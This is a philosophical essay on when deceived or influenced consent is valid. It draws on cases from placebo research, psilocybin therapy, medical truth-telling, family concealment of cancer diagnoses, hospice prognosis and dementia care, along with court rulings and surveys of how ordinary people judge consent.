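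Dworkin argues that if a man jumps from a window because he believes he will float upwards, we can stop him and say that he doesn't want to be hurt. It is harder to say this about a man who knows the accident statistics and still finds seat belts too much trouble. Dworkin is inclined to call the second man irrational, but he also warns that disputes about what rational people would accept may really be disputes about values.

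In most cases of planted belief, whether the person would consent depends on which version of them we imagine. Koch's patient would refuse to die if he knew that he had no cancer. The woman in the Sirius case would also refuse if she knew that there was no body in Switzerland. Dougherty's deal-breaker test already relied on this kind of hypothetical question.

Agnes's case is harder because she already knows the facts. It is unclear why a version of her who grew up elsewhere, and so had a different life, should speak for her. The elders can also appeal to a hypothetical Agnes. If she hesitates, they can say that she would agree if she saw clearly, by which they mean if she fully believed what they had taught her. An influencer can always get the answer he wants by asking what someone would say if she held the beliefs he hopes to instill.

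Relying on a guess about what someone would agree to is much safer when protecting her than when harming her. If I stop you from crossing the bridge and have guessed wrongly about what you want, you can still cross a few minutes later, when the interpreter arrives. But if the helper is wrong about what Agnes would want if she were clear-headed, nobody can undo the mistake. Dworkin suggests that rational people would accept some restrictions on themselves as a kind of insurance against decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and irreversible. They would not agree to an absolute ban on suicide, but they might well agree to an enforced waiting period, because they know that fear and depression can pass.

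### Agreement given in advance

The helper's remaining argument at least relies on actual consent, since Agnes did agree last month. The classic case of earlier consent is Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas once he heard the Sirens. Most people think the sailors were right to obey his first order rather than his later pleas.

Dougherty argues that a present refusal normally cancels earlier consent, but not if the person is now out of their mind. On this view, if a patient agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then begs the surgeon to stop, the surgeon may carry on, because pain and panic produced the refusal.

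Sun disagrees, and starts from a video that spread widely in 2013. In it, a woman called Jessica stands crying at the edge of a cliff, attached to a rope swing. She repeatedly tells her boyfriend Clayton not to push her. He promises not to, then laughs as he pushes her. Jessica later said in an interview that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that she was glad he had. Sun thinks Clayton wronged her even though she approved both before and after the push, because she was refusing when he pushed her.

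Sun's first reason is that wrongly ignoring a refusal is worse than wrongly respecting one, since Clayton would be doing something to Jessica's body without permission rather than making her miss a swing. So we should set a high standard for giving consent and a low one for withdrawing it, and fear can be a good reason to withdraw. The second reason is that Jessica could not have known everything relevant when she gave the instruction. She could watch dozens of videos about canyon swinging and still not know how she would feel at the edge. Sun's deeper reason is that consent protects our bodies as we experience them at the time, as well as the plans we make when calm, and that we have no authority to take this protection away from our future selves.

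One difficulty for the argument is the case of a woman who tells her family to take her to hospital if she ever becomes suicidal, even if she resists. Sun agrees that they should, but thinks they may reasonably feel something like guilt when she begs them not to. This seems right if they are justified mainly because they are saving her life. But the helper's only justification is last month's agreement, and he loses it if Agnes's hesitation cancels that agreement.

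### Permission to be deceived

In those cases the later self objects. But a person can also permit someone to change her beliefs, and the changed person may then happily agree to things, without anyone having to override her.

Researchers face a practical version of this problem when they study the placebo effect, because they may need to tell people that an inert cream is a strong painkiller. Revealing the lie beforehand may spoil the experiment, but participants who don't know about it haven't agreed to be lied to. Franklin Miller, David Wendler and Leora Swartzman proposed a compromise, authorised deception, in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (2005). The researchers tell volunteers in advance that they have deliberately misdescribed some part of the study, without saying which part, and explain everything at the end. Anyone who objects to being deceived can decline to take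 part.

In a 2010 study of experimentally induced pain, Andrea Martin and Joel Katz found that the placebo effect was just as large among people who had been warned that they might be deceived, even though the warning could have made them suspicious. One experiment can't show that this holds for every kind of study, but it undermines the claim that researchers have to deceive people without asking their permission. Doctors who deceive patients without permission need a different defence.

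Volunteers who accept these terms agree to be deceived without knowing what the deception will be, so it matters that the deception has limits. Under the proposal, an ethics committee confirms that the consent form describes the main risks accurately. The volunteer allows the researchers to mislead her about the cream, but not about whether it might burn her. Her permission to be deceived therefore doesn't have to stand in for consent to a hidden harm.

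### Psilocybin and the comforting delusion

Some treatments change beliefs that matter far more than a belief about what is in a cream. Researchers have given psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms, to people who are depressed or anxious because they have cancer. In a 2016 trial, Roland Griffiths and colleagues gave 51 patients with life-threatening diagnoses a high dose and a very low dose in separate sessions, in random order. Six months later, about 80% were still much less depressed and anxious, and they were also less afraid of death.

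Manish Agrawal and colleagues later gave a single dose, with psychological support, to 30 patients who had both cancer and major depression. In a follow-up published in 2025, about half of the 28 patients they tracked were still substantially less depressed after two years. This study had no control group, and even in the 2016 trial many patients could probably tell which dose they had taken, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in either study came from the drug.

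Many patients treated with psychedelics report a mystical experience, such as a sense of joining a universal mind, and those who have stronger experiences of this kind tend to improve more. This raises the worry that the treatment works by giving frightened people a comforting delusion. In *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021), the philosopher Chris Letheby assumes for the sake of argument that there is no universal mind, but argues that patients improve mainly because the drug loosens their rigid ideas about themselves, not because they believe in such a mind. On this account, they can see their fears and habits as less fixed than they had thought, which can be a genuine insight. Some patients come away with false beliefs, but Letheby thinks this drawback is often small compared with the benefit.

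This is a good answer to the charge that the treatment is a fraud, though it depends on a theory of how the drug works that researchers are still testing. The question of consent is partly separate. A patient can agree to a treatment that may give her false beliefs, just as she can agree to one that may make her sick, if someone has warned her. William Smith and Dominic Sisti argued in *Ethics and Ego Dissolution* (2021) that psilocybin needs a fuller consent process than ordinary psychiatric drugs, partly because it can change a patient's personality and view of the world.

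Suppose Ruth, who has cancer, takes psilocybin to ease her fear of dying. She comes out of the session convinced that death is a return to something larger. A month later, a researcher invites her to join a trial of a drug that may well kill her. She would have refused before the session, but she cheerfully accepts because death no longer seems bad to her.

The form Ruth signed before taking psilocybin doesn't cover joining a dangerous trial. She agreed to a change in her beliefs in order to feel less afraid, and nobody had mentioned the trial. Her new agreement has to be valid on its own, and the researcher who relies on it should find out how much it depends on the session. It may turn out to be valid if, for example, she has thought about her new outlook for weeks, discussed it with sceptical friends and decided that it is hers.

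The case would be different if she had considered the harm while she was still afraid of it. Suppose a man needs a risky operation, decides he wants it, and asks a hypnotist to take away his terror so he can go through with it. The surgeon can rely on his decision because he made it before anyone altered his feelings. If the surgeon then suggests a second, riskier operation while the man is still unafraid, the earlier decision does not support his agreement to the new one.

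Ruth's refusals need much less scrutiny. If her new outlook leads her to turn down another round of chemotherapy, her doctors can ask her about it and give her time, but they can't treat her without her permission. This follows from Sun's point that it should be harder to give consent than to withdraw it.

Accepting a harm in advance raises a further problem when the altered belief removes the wish to object. Jessica could still say no at the edge of the cliff. A person who had asked others to make her welcome her own death would keep the right to change her mind, but might no longer have any motive to use it. Participants in a placebo study are told the truth at the end. To give the person who asked to welcome her death the same protection, whoever changed her beliefs would have to undo the change while she was still alive and ask her again.

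## Deceiving patients for their own good, in hospitals and hospices

Doctors who hide a bad diagnosis usually haven't asked the patient's permission, whereas researchers can ask volunteers for permission before misleading them about a placebo. Most people who defend these doctors don't claim that the patient consented. They argue, paternalistically, that the deception spares the patient enough suffering to justify bypassing the patient's choice.

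### The case for a kind lie

A man is on the operating table with a ruptured aorta, the body's main artery, and the anaesthetist knows the patient's chances are poor. Just before the man goes under, he asks, "I am going to be all right, aren't I, doctor?" *Can deceiving patients be morally acceptable?* (Sokol, 2007) argues that the anaesthetist may say yes. The man has only seconds of consciousness left, too few to come to terms with the truth. An honest answer that didn't terrify him would take quick thinking, and "we'll do our very best" might make him suspicious. He is also very unlikely to find out that he was deceived.

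Sokol sets strict conditions on such lies and expects few proposed deceptions to meet them. Doctors should treat doubtful cases as deception, so that they can't excuse a half-truth as tact. They must say what the deception is for, whether it will work and whether an honest alternative exists. If evasion would work as well as a lie, they should prefer evasion. They then weigh the reasons for deceiving against the damage to the patient's autonomy and to trust, and the risk that they will deceive more easily next time. Finally, they must be able to defend the decision before a professional body or a court, and must believe that the patient, knowing all the facts, would probably have agreed to be deceived.

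The last check relies on hypothetical consent, which Enoch regards as a fair substitute for actual consent only when nobody can ask the person. Nobody can ask the man on the table, but a doctor who treats someone for months can ask early on how much bad news they would want to hear. So the check does least to justify deception in slow illnesses such as cancer, where doctors have most often practised it.

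The best-known critic of medical lying is the philosopher Sissela Bok, who wrote *Lying* (1978). Bok begins with what she calls the principle of veracity. *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies* (Cox and Fritz, 2016) explains this as the principle that lying, unlike telling the truth, needs a reason. Bok also asks people who are considering a lie to see it from the position of the person deceived. Doctors had argued that they could never know the whole truth, but Bok answered that uncertainty doesn't excuse saying something one believes to be false. They had also argued that patients didn't want bad news and would be harmed by it. Bok answered that most patients say they want to know, and that doctors exaggerate the harm of honesty and overlook its benefits.

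Bok conceded that paternalism is sometimes right. In a column excerpted in Skeptical Doctor's *paternalistic over ride* (2011), the writer and doctor Theodore Dalrymple argues from this that if doctors must first decide whether a case is an exception, some principle must rank above the patient's right to decide. That may be so, but doctors aren't necessarily good judges of when the principle applies, since deciding that a patient couldn't bear the truth also spares them a painful conversation.

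Deception can also harm people other than the patient. One published reply to *Can deceiving patients be morally acceptable?* pointed out that colleagues who witness the lie are potential patients too. A nurse who hears the anaesthetist lie to a patient may remember it when she needs surgery herself.

Many readers will think they would still lie to the man with the ruptured aorta, and they may be right. Gerald Dworkin, whose early work on paternalism stressed consent, has defended some medical lies to fully competent patients. According to *An "ethics of strangers"?* (2024), the examples in this debate include delaying the truth until someone is readier to hear it, and protecting someone from a harsh truth that could do no good. Sokol's example of a mother who asks whether her dead daughter suffered is of the second kind.

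### Comforting a patient and getting an agreement

Cox and Fritz describe a case in which the patient, unlike the mother or the man on the table, has a decision to make that depends on the answer. A medical student wants to practise inserting a cannula, a thin tube that goes into a vein. Her patient, Fisher, asks whether she has done it before. She has practised only on dummies, but she says yes because she fears he will otherwise refuse. He agrees. A second student, also fearing a refusal, doesn't tell her patient, Griffiths, that she is a student. He assumes she is experienced and agrees too.

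Cox and Fritz use the two cases to ask whether lying is worse than staying silent. The similarity between the cases matters more for consent, because each student hid a fact to avoid a refusal. The main difference is that Fisher's question showed that experience mattered to him, while Griffiths might not have cared.

A lie told only to comfort someone may still wrong them. The man on the table, for example, might have wanted to send his wife a message. But the surgeon isn't relying on that lie for permission to operate. When a doctor lies to get a patient to accept treatment, the doctor makes the decision and then treats it as the patient's, so the signed consent form can't justify the treatment. The doctor would have to justify it without consent, which is very hard when the patient was awake, competent and able to answer an honest question.

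A lie told only to comfort a patient can later determine her treatment, even if nobody says anything new. For example, a doctor tells a woman with spreading cancer on Monday that she is doing well, just to cheer her up. On Thursday she has to choose between more chemotherapy and going home, and she chooses chemotherapy because she believes she is doing well. If the doctor accepts her choice without correcting her, the lie has determined her decision.

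### The therapeutic exception

The law in many countries lets doctors withhold some information that would harm the patient. Lawyers call this the therapeutic exception, or therapeutic privilege. Two leading cases show how little it covers.

In 1959, Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk, had an operation for back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, put the risk of paralysis at about 1% but didn't mention it. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied, "not anymore than any other operation." The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. He recovered only partly. Spence later testified that telling patients about the risk might put them off surgery they needed or cause psychological reactions that would spoil the result.

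In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington held that doctors may withhold information if it would make a patient too ill or distraught to decide rationally, or would cause psychological damage, but not merely because the patient might refuse a treatment they think necessary. The court warned that the exception could otherwise "devour the disclosure rule itself".

The UK Supreme Court made the same distinction in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery's diabetes raised the risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth to 9–10%. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, and later testified that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which the obstetrician thought was against their interests. The baby did get stuck and was left severely disabled. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to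 make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. Doctors may withhold information about a risk if they reasonably think that disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not to prevent a choice that the doctor considers bad.

Both courts therefore let doctors withhold information when hearing it would itself harm the patient, but not when the only harm would come from the patient's decision. A doctor could try to get around this rule by claiming that fear of paralysis would have left Canterbury unable to think. But a frightened person can still weigh a risk, and a refusal made in fear is normally still a decision.

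When the exception does apply, it excuses the doctor from disclosing a risk, but it doesn't mean that the patient has accepted that risk. In *Montgomery*, the judges mentioned it alongside the emergency treatment of unconscious patients, who haven't agreed to anything. Like the passer-by who breaks a car window to save a baby, the doctor has to justify the act by the good it does.

The judges also said that a patient may choose not to hear about the risks. This is different, because the patient has made the decision and can change it by asking a question.

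### How American doctors changed their minds

In 1961, Donald Oken reported that 90% of the 219 Chicago physicians he surveyed generally didn't tell patients that they had cancer. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* cites a 1960 survey of 5,000 physicians, in which only 16% said they always told the patient. The public was more in favour of telling patients. In American surveys in 1948, 1955 and 1962, between 60% and 64% of people said clearly that a patient with cancer should be told.

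For *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, Novack and colleagues (1979) sent Oken's questionnaire to 699 doctors at a university hospital. Only 264 replied, and 97% of them preferred to tell patients they had cancer. Doctors who still withheld the diagnosis may have been less willing to say so, but the rise from 10% in Oken's survey is too large for that to explain all of it.

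Both groups said they based their policies mainly on clinical experience, which is odd because the policies were opposite. Doctors who never tell patients they have cancer don't see how patients cope with knowing. Oken's respondents could therefore have practiced for decades without learning whether telling the truth harmed patients.

Doctors now disclose the diagnosis much more readily than they discuss how long the patient has left. Pallimed's *Oncologists' prognostic disclosures* (2008) describes a survey in which 98% of American cancer specialists said they told terminally ill patients that they would die of the disease, but only about half routinely estimated how long those patients had left.

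### When the family asks for silence

In much of the world, doctors give bad news to the family first, and the family may ask them not to tell the patient. *Truth Telling to the Patient* (Fan, 2000) defends this practice in East Asia. Fan argues that Western medical ethics has the individual decide, while the Confucian tradition has the family decide, because it flourishes and suffers as a whole. In Fan's view, a sick person shouldn't have to hear bad news from a stranger and sign forms alone, so the family takes on that burden and decides in the patient's best interests. *Truth telling in medicine* (Fan and Li, 2004) extends the defence to outright lies when these are needed to achieve what the family thinks best.

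Fan goes beyond ordinary paternalism by denying that anyone has bypassed the person entitled to decide. The arrangement resembles a couple's joint bank account, from which either partner may pay a bill. The comparison works well if the patient has agreed to the arrangement. Someone who says "talk to my son, I don't want to know" has used their own authority, as the judges in *Montgomery* allowed.

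But if nobody has asked the patient, the family is guessing what the patient wants, and surveys suggest that families often guess wrong. Nie collects many of these surveys in *The "Cultural Differences" Argument and Its Misconceptions*. In a 1995 telephone survey in Hong Kong, 95% of 1,138 adults said they would want to know their diagnosis even if it was grave. In a Beijing hospital clinic, 73% of patients wanted doctors to tell them of a cancer diagnosis, alone or with their family, but more than three quarters of relatives wanted doctors to tell only the family. Of 180 nurses surveyed in Shandong, about 93% would want to know if they were seriously ill, yet 72% would keep the truth from their patients.

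Nie admits that some of these surveys had weak samples, and healthy people may not know what they would want when ill. Drawing on the biographies of hundreds of physicians, Nie also argues that Chinese doctors spoke openly to dying patients for many centuries, and that the modern practice of concealment comes in good part from older Western medicine. Even if Nie is wrong about the history, a doctor can't infer from a custom what a particular patient wants. In the Beijing survey, 26% of patients did want only their family to know.

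Asking patients is therefore better than applying either rule to everyone. In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, Blackhall and colleagues (1995) found that only 28% of the Korean Americans and 41% of the Mexican Americans they surveyed thought the patient should make decisions about life support, compared with 60% or more of the African Americans and European Americans. They suggested that doctors ask patients whether they want to receive information and decide for themselves or leave this to their families. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's end-of-life casebook gives similar advice, and adds that staff may withhold information from someone who doesn't want it but shouldn't lie.

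Practice is changing slowly. *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China* (2023) reports that Chinese cancer doctors still tend to defer to families who prefer concealment, although the law increasingly favours telling patients directly. In *Disclosure of true medical information* (2024), a study from Bangladesh, families instructed doctors to hide the prognosis, and some patients and doctors approved of this. But most of the relatives of people with advanced lung cancer interviewed for *The sky on our shoulders* (2026) had told the patient about the illness. Some thought that treatment required telling the patient and that hiding the illness was impractical. One said that the patient was a university graduate and would have worked it out.

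Fan leaves open whether a family may refuse treatment for a competent patient without consulting them, which is probably the most important question. If the decision really belonged to the family as a unit, the answer should clearly be yes. Fan's hesitation suggests that patients keep some authority over their own bodies that their families can't exercise for them.

### Mistaken patients whom nobody need have deceived

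Telling patients the truth doesn't guarantee that they will believe it. *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread at diagnosis. Chemotherapy could relieve their symptoms and add weeks or months of life, but it couldn't cure them. Four to seven months after diagnosis, interviewers asked how likely the patients had thought a cure was after talking with their doctors. Only "not at all likely" counted as accurate, and 69% of the patients with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer did not give that answer.

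These figures don't mean that most patients expected a cure, since "a little likely" and "don't know" also counted as wrong. Some patients may have known they had no chance of a cure but been unwilling to say so to a stranger on the telephone. Other studies have found different rates, partly because they asked different questions. In a multicentre Spanish study, *Clinicians' and Advanced Cancer Patients' Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity* (2023), 74% of patients misjudged whether treatment could cure them. In the much smaller *Patients and family caregivers report high treatment expectations during palliative chemotherapy* (2021), 21% of patients believed that treatment would cure them.

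Weeks and colleagues also asked patients how well their doctors listened, explained things and answered questions. Patients who gave perfect scores had nearly twice the odds of being mistaken about a cure as those who scored their doctors below 80 out of 100. Patients may like optimistic doctors, or hopeful people may give higher scores. The researchers didn't record what the doctors had said, so we can't tell from the study how the mistakes arose. But they warned that honest doctors might get worse ratings.

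If none of the doctors lied, the worth of a mistaken patient's consent depends partly on whether the mistake changed their decision. Someone who would have taken the drugs just to live a few more weeks has consented on almost any view. But Weeks and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients would accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of a cure, yet would refuse the same treatment if it offered a substantially longer life but no chance of a cure. The lack of any chance of a cure is a deal-breaker for these patients, so Dougherty's original theory implies that they didn't consent, whereas the old legal rule implies that they did because they knew what drugs they were getting.

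Bromwich and Millum's distinction between disclosure and understanding gives a more reasonable answer. A doctor who has explained clearly that the drugs can't cure the patient, and has checked that she took this in, may treat her even if she privately hopes for a miracle. The court in *Canterbury* likewise held that doctors do their duty by making a reasonable effort to inform, even if the patient doesn't fully grasp the explanation.

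The case is different if the doctor can see that the patient hasn't understood. Weeks and colleagues describe an observational study in which doctors and patients moved quickly from the prognosis to the treatment schedule, and both came away falsely optimistic. A doctor who knows that talk of scans and appointments leaves patients expecting a cure has induced that belief, even if nobody said anything untrue. If the patient would refuse treatment without that belief, the doctor is in much the same position as the student who let Griffiths assume that she was experienced. Doctors usually give chemotherapy in cycles, so before the next one they can ask, "What are you hoping this will do for you?"

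### Concealment in hospices

Hospices care for people whom doctors expect to die soon, but some of these patients may not know that they are dying. In the United States, Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, requires patients who enter a hospice to sign a statement choosing comfort care over treatment meant to cure their terminal illness. A patient who signs it without knowing that she is dying can't understand what she is giving up.

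Lamont and Christakis (2001), in *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, telephoned the doctors of 326 cancer patients who had just entered five Chicago hospices. They asked each doctor for a best estimate of how long the patient would live, and then what the doctor would say if the patient insisted on a figure. In the 300 cases with usable answers, doctors said they would give their real estimate in 37%, no estimate in 23% and a different estimate in 40%. About 70% of the different estimates were longer than the real ones. The rest were shorter, which is harder to explain as an attempt to be kind.

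The doctors' deliberate changes to their estimates were smaller than their honest mistakes. Their median private estimate was 75 days and the median they would give patients was 90, but the patients lived for a median of 26. So even a frank doctor would have led many patients to think they had far more time than they did. A patient who puts off a reconciliation for a month loses it whether or not the doctor knowingly changed the figure, but has been deceived only if the doctor did. An honest doctor should therefore say how unreliable such estimates are.

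Families often take part in the concealment. In *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress* (2026), the moral conflict physicians reported most often was withholding information at a family's request. Keeping the secret gets harder as the illness progresses. Relatives interviewed for *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (2026), a Chinese study, said they struggled to find believable reasons for each new treatment. Near the end, they had to decide whether to continue treatment or tell the patient everything, and they often disagreed.

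By then the concealment does more than comfort the patient. A man who thinks he has an ulcer can't sensibly choose between another operation and going home, so his children choose for him, and they may not choose what he would. *Who defines good and bad?* (2026) describes how Chinese children may feel that respect for a parent obliges them to insist on treatment, while the parent might prefer a more comfortable death.

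### Does the truth do harm?

The paternalist's defence depends on the factual claim that the truth would make patients miserable, destroy their hope or damage their trust. In *Outcomes of Prognostic Disclosure* (2015), Andrea Enzinger and colleagues followed 590 Americans with advanced cancer, whose median survival was about five months. Although 71% wanted to know their life expectancy, only 18% remembered a doctor telling them. Those who remembered being told had much more realistic expectations. After adjustment for other differences, they were no sadder or more anxious than the others and rated their relationship with their doctor no worse.

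This wasn't an experiment. Doctors may have told the truth mainly to patients who seemed able to cope with it, and some patients who took it badly may have put it out of their minds. Randomised trials help with the first problem. In one, Rachelle Bernacki and colleagues (2019) trained some cancer clinicians to hold structured conversations about serious illness, including the prognosis, and compared their patients with those of untrained clinicians. Fourteen weeks later, about 5% of the trained clinicians' patients had moderate or severe anxiety, compared with 10% of the others, and depression was also about half as common. The conversations didn't improve the trial's two main outcomes, how well care matched patients' goals and how peaceful patients felt. They also involved much more than giving a prognosis, so the trial supports careful conversation rather than blunt announcements.

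Patients may like doctors less for telling them the truth. In 2015, Kimberson Tanco and colleagues showed 100 patients with advanced cancer two videos in which actors played doctors. Both doctors expressed the same amount of empathy, but one was more optimistic about further treatment. Patients judged that doctor more compassionate, and more of them preferred him. This fits Weeks and colleagues' finding about communication scores. It also suggests why doctors might sincerely believe that patients can't bear the truth.

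The truth may still harm some patients. *Accuracy of curability expectations in patients with gastrointestinal cancers* (2022) notes that a prognosis can cause distress, although skilled clinicians can help patients take it in without losing hope. But the evidence counts against a general policy of concealment. A doctor who wants to deceive a particular patient needs some reason to think that this patient would do worse than most if told the truth.

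### Dementia

Some people can't retain the truth. A woman with advanced dementia asks every evening when her husband will be home. He died nine years ago. If the nurse tells her, she grieves as if for the first time, and by the next evening she has forgotten. Telling her the truth causes her pain without the usual benefits, such as being able to plan or mourn.

This may be the best case for lying to a patient, and care staff often do it. When Ian James and colleagues surveyed 112 of them for *Lying to people with dementia* (2006), nearly all said they had lied to residents. But the nurse may not need to lie. She could say, "You're missing him. What was he like?" This is honest enough and may calm the woman just as well. If it doesn't, saying that he is at work is defensible because it spares her pain. Her relief isn't consent, and she can't consent if she is too ill to understand the question.

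A comforting lie can also be used to manage her. Suppose her son wants to move her into a nursing home and tells her that her husband is waiting there, so she happily gets into the car. He may be right that she can't live alone any longer, but he shouldn't think that she agreed to move.

Hiding medication raises the same problem. In *Concealment of drugs in food and beverages in nursing homes* (2005), Øyvind Kirkevold and Knut Engedal found that staff in Norwegian nursing homes had mixed drugs into the food or drink of 11% of residents in ordinary units within one week, and 17% in special dementia units. Staff had recorded the practice in the notes of only 40% of these residents. A resident who unknowingly eats a crushed tablet in a spoonful of jam hasn't consented to the drug. *The Ethics of Truth-Telling in Health-Care Settings* (2018) calls such concealment legally and ethically unacceptable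 when the patient can decide for himself. If he can't, staff might justify it by showing that he needs the drug and that they have tried to give it openly. They should record this justification and review it regularly, because a hidden sedative also makes a ward quieter, and it should be clear whether the drug was given for the patient's benefit or the staff's.

### Walter and his son

Walter is 74 and has advanced cancer. He lives in a hospice but still has dialysis three times a week because his kidneys have failed. The dialysis exhausts him, but he continues it because he hopes to hear from his son Peter, who hasn't spoken to him in years. His daughter Helen can't bear to watch this. One evening she tells him that Peter has phoned, forgives him, and can't get there in time. In fact, Peter hasn't answered any of her messages.

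Walter cries, sleeps well for the first time in weeks, and in the morning tells the doctor he is finished with dialysis. He knows he will probably die within a week or two. On the second day, a nurse tells the doctor what Helen did.

If Helen had said that Walter's kidneys had recovered, he would have been mistaken about the act itself. Her actual lie concerned only his reasons, so under the old legal rule his agreement stands. But Helen knew that he was living for that phone call, so she had good reason to expect that inventing it would end his wish for treatment. Even if she meant only to comfort him, his decision doesn't release her from her duty not to cause his death by deceiving him.

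The doctor's position is less simple because Walter is refusing something. As with Ruth's chemotherapy, nobody may treat him while he objects. But a refusal can also be defective. In *Re T* (1992), the English Court of Appeal held that doctors could give blood to an unconscious woman who had earlier refused it, partly because her mother's influence had overridden her will and partly because staff had wrongly reassured her about the alternatives. Walter is still conscious, so the doctor can tell him the truth and ask him again instead of needing a court to decide whether his refusal is valid.

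There is a decent argument for saying nothing, since Walter is at peace, the cancer will kill him soon anyway, and Peter may never call. Sokol's last check might also seem to support silence, because Walter could well have wanted someone to tell him on his deathbed that his son forgave him. But that doesn't mean he wanted the belief to determine when he died, and he had put up with dialysis three times a week for the chance of a real call.

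The doctor also has very little time, because each missed session brings Walter closer to being unable to decide. The doctor could begin by saying, "I've learned something about your family that might change your mind about dialysis. It may upset you. Do you want to know?" The question will disturb some of his peace, and he may guess the answer. If he wants to know, Helen or the doctor should tell him, and the dialysis team should be ready to take him back that day. If he says he would rather leave things as they are, he is choosing not to know, and the doctor can respect his decision to stop dialysis.

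## Where the views disagree, and how ordinary people judge deceived consent

Walter's agreement is valid under the old legal rule but not under other views. The table shows what each view implies about six people. "Yes" means that the person's agreement gave permission to whoever influenced them or, in Agnes's case, to the man who offered to help her die.

| Person | Deal-breaker view | Act-only view | Origin view | Approval at another time |
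|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman in the Sirius case | No | No | No | No |
| The husband in the feigned pact | No | Yes | Mostly no | No, unless his second drink counts |
| Koch's patient with the invented cancer | No, if we describe the act broadly | Yes | Mostly no | No |
| Walter, comforted in the hospice | No, if we describe the act broadly | Yes | Partly | Only if he agrees again once he knows |
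| Agnes, taught to value self-sacrifice | Yes | Yes | Depends on her upbringing | Depends on which Agnes we ask |
| A patient who let researchers mislead her about a cream | Usually yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On all four views, the woman in the Sirius case gave no permission, although on the act-only view this holds only if her expectation of a life in Switzerland counts as a mistake about the act.

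In the next three rows the act-only view differs from all the others. The husband, Koch's patient and Walter all knew that they would die, and on this view their reasons don't matter. On the origin view the answer is a matter of degree, because it depends on how far a wrong done to the person shaped the wish. The doctor's lie gave his patient a wish to die that the patient wouldn't otherwise have had, whereas dialysis had exhausted Walter before Helen said anything.

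The fourth view usually agrees with the deal-breaker view about lies, because both can depend on what the person would say on learning the truth. Walter is still alive to give that answer. The husband is a possible exception, because someone might call his second drink an informed answer, though a weak one since the first was already lethal.

Under the deal-breaker and act-only views, the helper can rely on Agnes's consent because she knows the facts. Only the origin view gives a reason to doubt it. The fourth view can't settle the case because it doesn't specify which version of Agnes should answer.

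The patient in the last row has given what *Honesty in Human Subject Research* describes as a waiver of her right not to be deceived. Her case is somewhat hard for the deal-breaker view to explain if she would have refused an inert cream. The best reply for defenders of that view is that she knew and accepted that the researchers would mislead her about something.

### What would change someone's mind

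Suppose two surgeons each want to steal a healthy kidney. One tells his patient that he is taking out her appendix. The other tells his patient that her kidney is cancerous. Both patients agree, and both lose a healthy kidney. On the act-only view, only the second surgeon had permission, because his patient knew he would remove her kidney. This should trouble fair-minded people who hold the view, since a surgeon could pick whichever story he guessed his patient would believe.

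The view that every decisive lie undoes consent is harder to accept when someone other than the liar relies on that consent. A woman gives her brother a kidney after he tells her he has forgiven her for an old quarrel. He hasn't, and she would have refused if she had known. If his lie undid her consent entirely, the surgeon, who had never heard of the quarrel, operated on her without permission. It seems more natural to say that the surgeon had her permission but that her brother can't appeal to it when she finds out.

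That answer makes sense only if it matters where a mistake came from. Bromwich and Millum's idea of control can explain it, because the brother controlled the woman's decision and the surgeon didn't. Someone who thinks validity depends only on what she believed can't explain it, because she believed the same things whoever relied on her agreement. But the source of a mistake can't be all that matters, because Taylor's patient who expected a tube down her throat hadn't agreed to an incision, although nobody had lied to her.

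Philosophers also disagree about whether innocent mistakes reduce autonomy. Arnon Keren and Ori Lev, according to Taylor, hold that false beliefs reduce it but ignorance doesn't. Taylor denies that either does. Suppose two patients take a drug with a dangerous side effect, one believing that it is safe and the other never having wondered. Anyone who thinks that their choices are equally autonomous has a reason to reject Keren and Lev's position.

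Feinberg held that graver and less reversible harms require more voluntary choices. Someone who prefers a single standard can reply that gravity already counts in another way, because acting without consent is worse when more is at stake. The case of a woman with mild dementia who can agree to a haircut but not to an amputation seems to support Feinberg, although an amputation is also harder to understand. A better test would compare two drinks, one that will make her sleep for an hour and one that will kill her. If she needs to understand the second drink's effect better than the first's, gravity raises the standard for valid consent. If we only need to be surer that she understands it, gravity affects how much evidence we should collect.

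The remaining dispute is about whether consent can be partial, as Enoch and Pettigrew think. Pettigrew's example of the friend with the ornament is the case most likely to persuade a doubter, because the offer seems to make taking the ornament less wrong without making it right. A doubter can reply that permission is all or nothing, even though wrongs come in degrees. Agnes's helper must either act or not, and telling him that he has partial permission doesn't help him decide. Anyone who believes in partial consent has to say how much is enough for him to act, which makes the view look a lot like Feinberg's.

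### What people say about deceived consent

In 2018 a jury trying the comedian Bill Cosby for sexual assault asked for the legal definition of consent. The judge answered that "the jury will decide what consent means to them". So jurors sometimes decide cases using the ordinary understanding of the word, which is closer to the old legal rule than to most philosophers' views.

Roseanna Sommers, a psychologist and law professor, studied how ordinary people judge deceived consent in *Commonsense Consent* (2020). She gave American adults short stories online. In the first set, one person has a deal-breaker, another knowingly lies about it, and the first then agrees. Dougherty's original theory implies that none of the deceived people consented.

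In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men. Frank falsely tells her he isn't married, and she agrees to sleep with him. A hundred people rated how far Ellen had consented, from 0 to 100. Their average was 77, and only 12% chose a number below the midpoint. They still rated Frank's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness. When Sommers swapped the sexes in a separate study, the ratings didn't change significantly.

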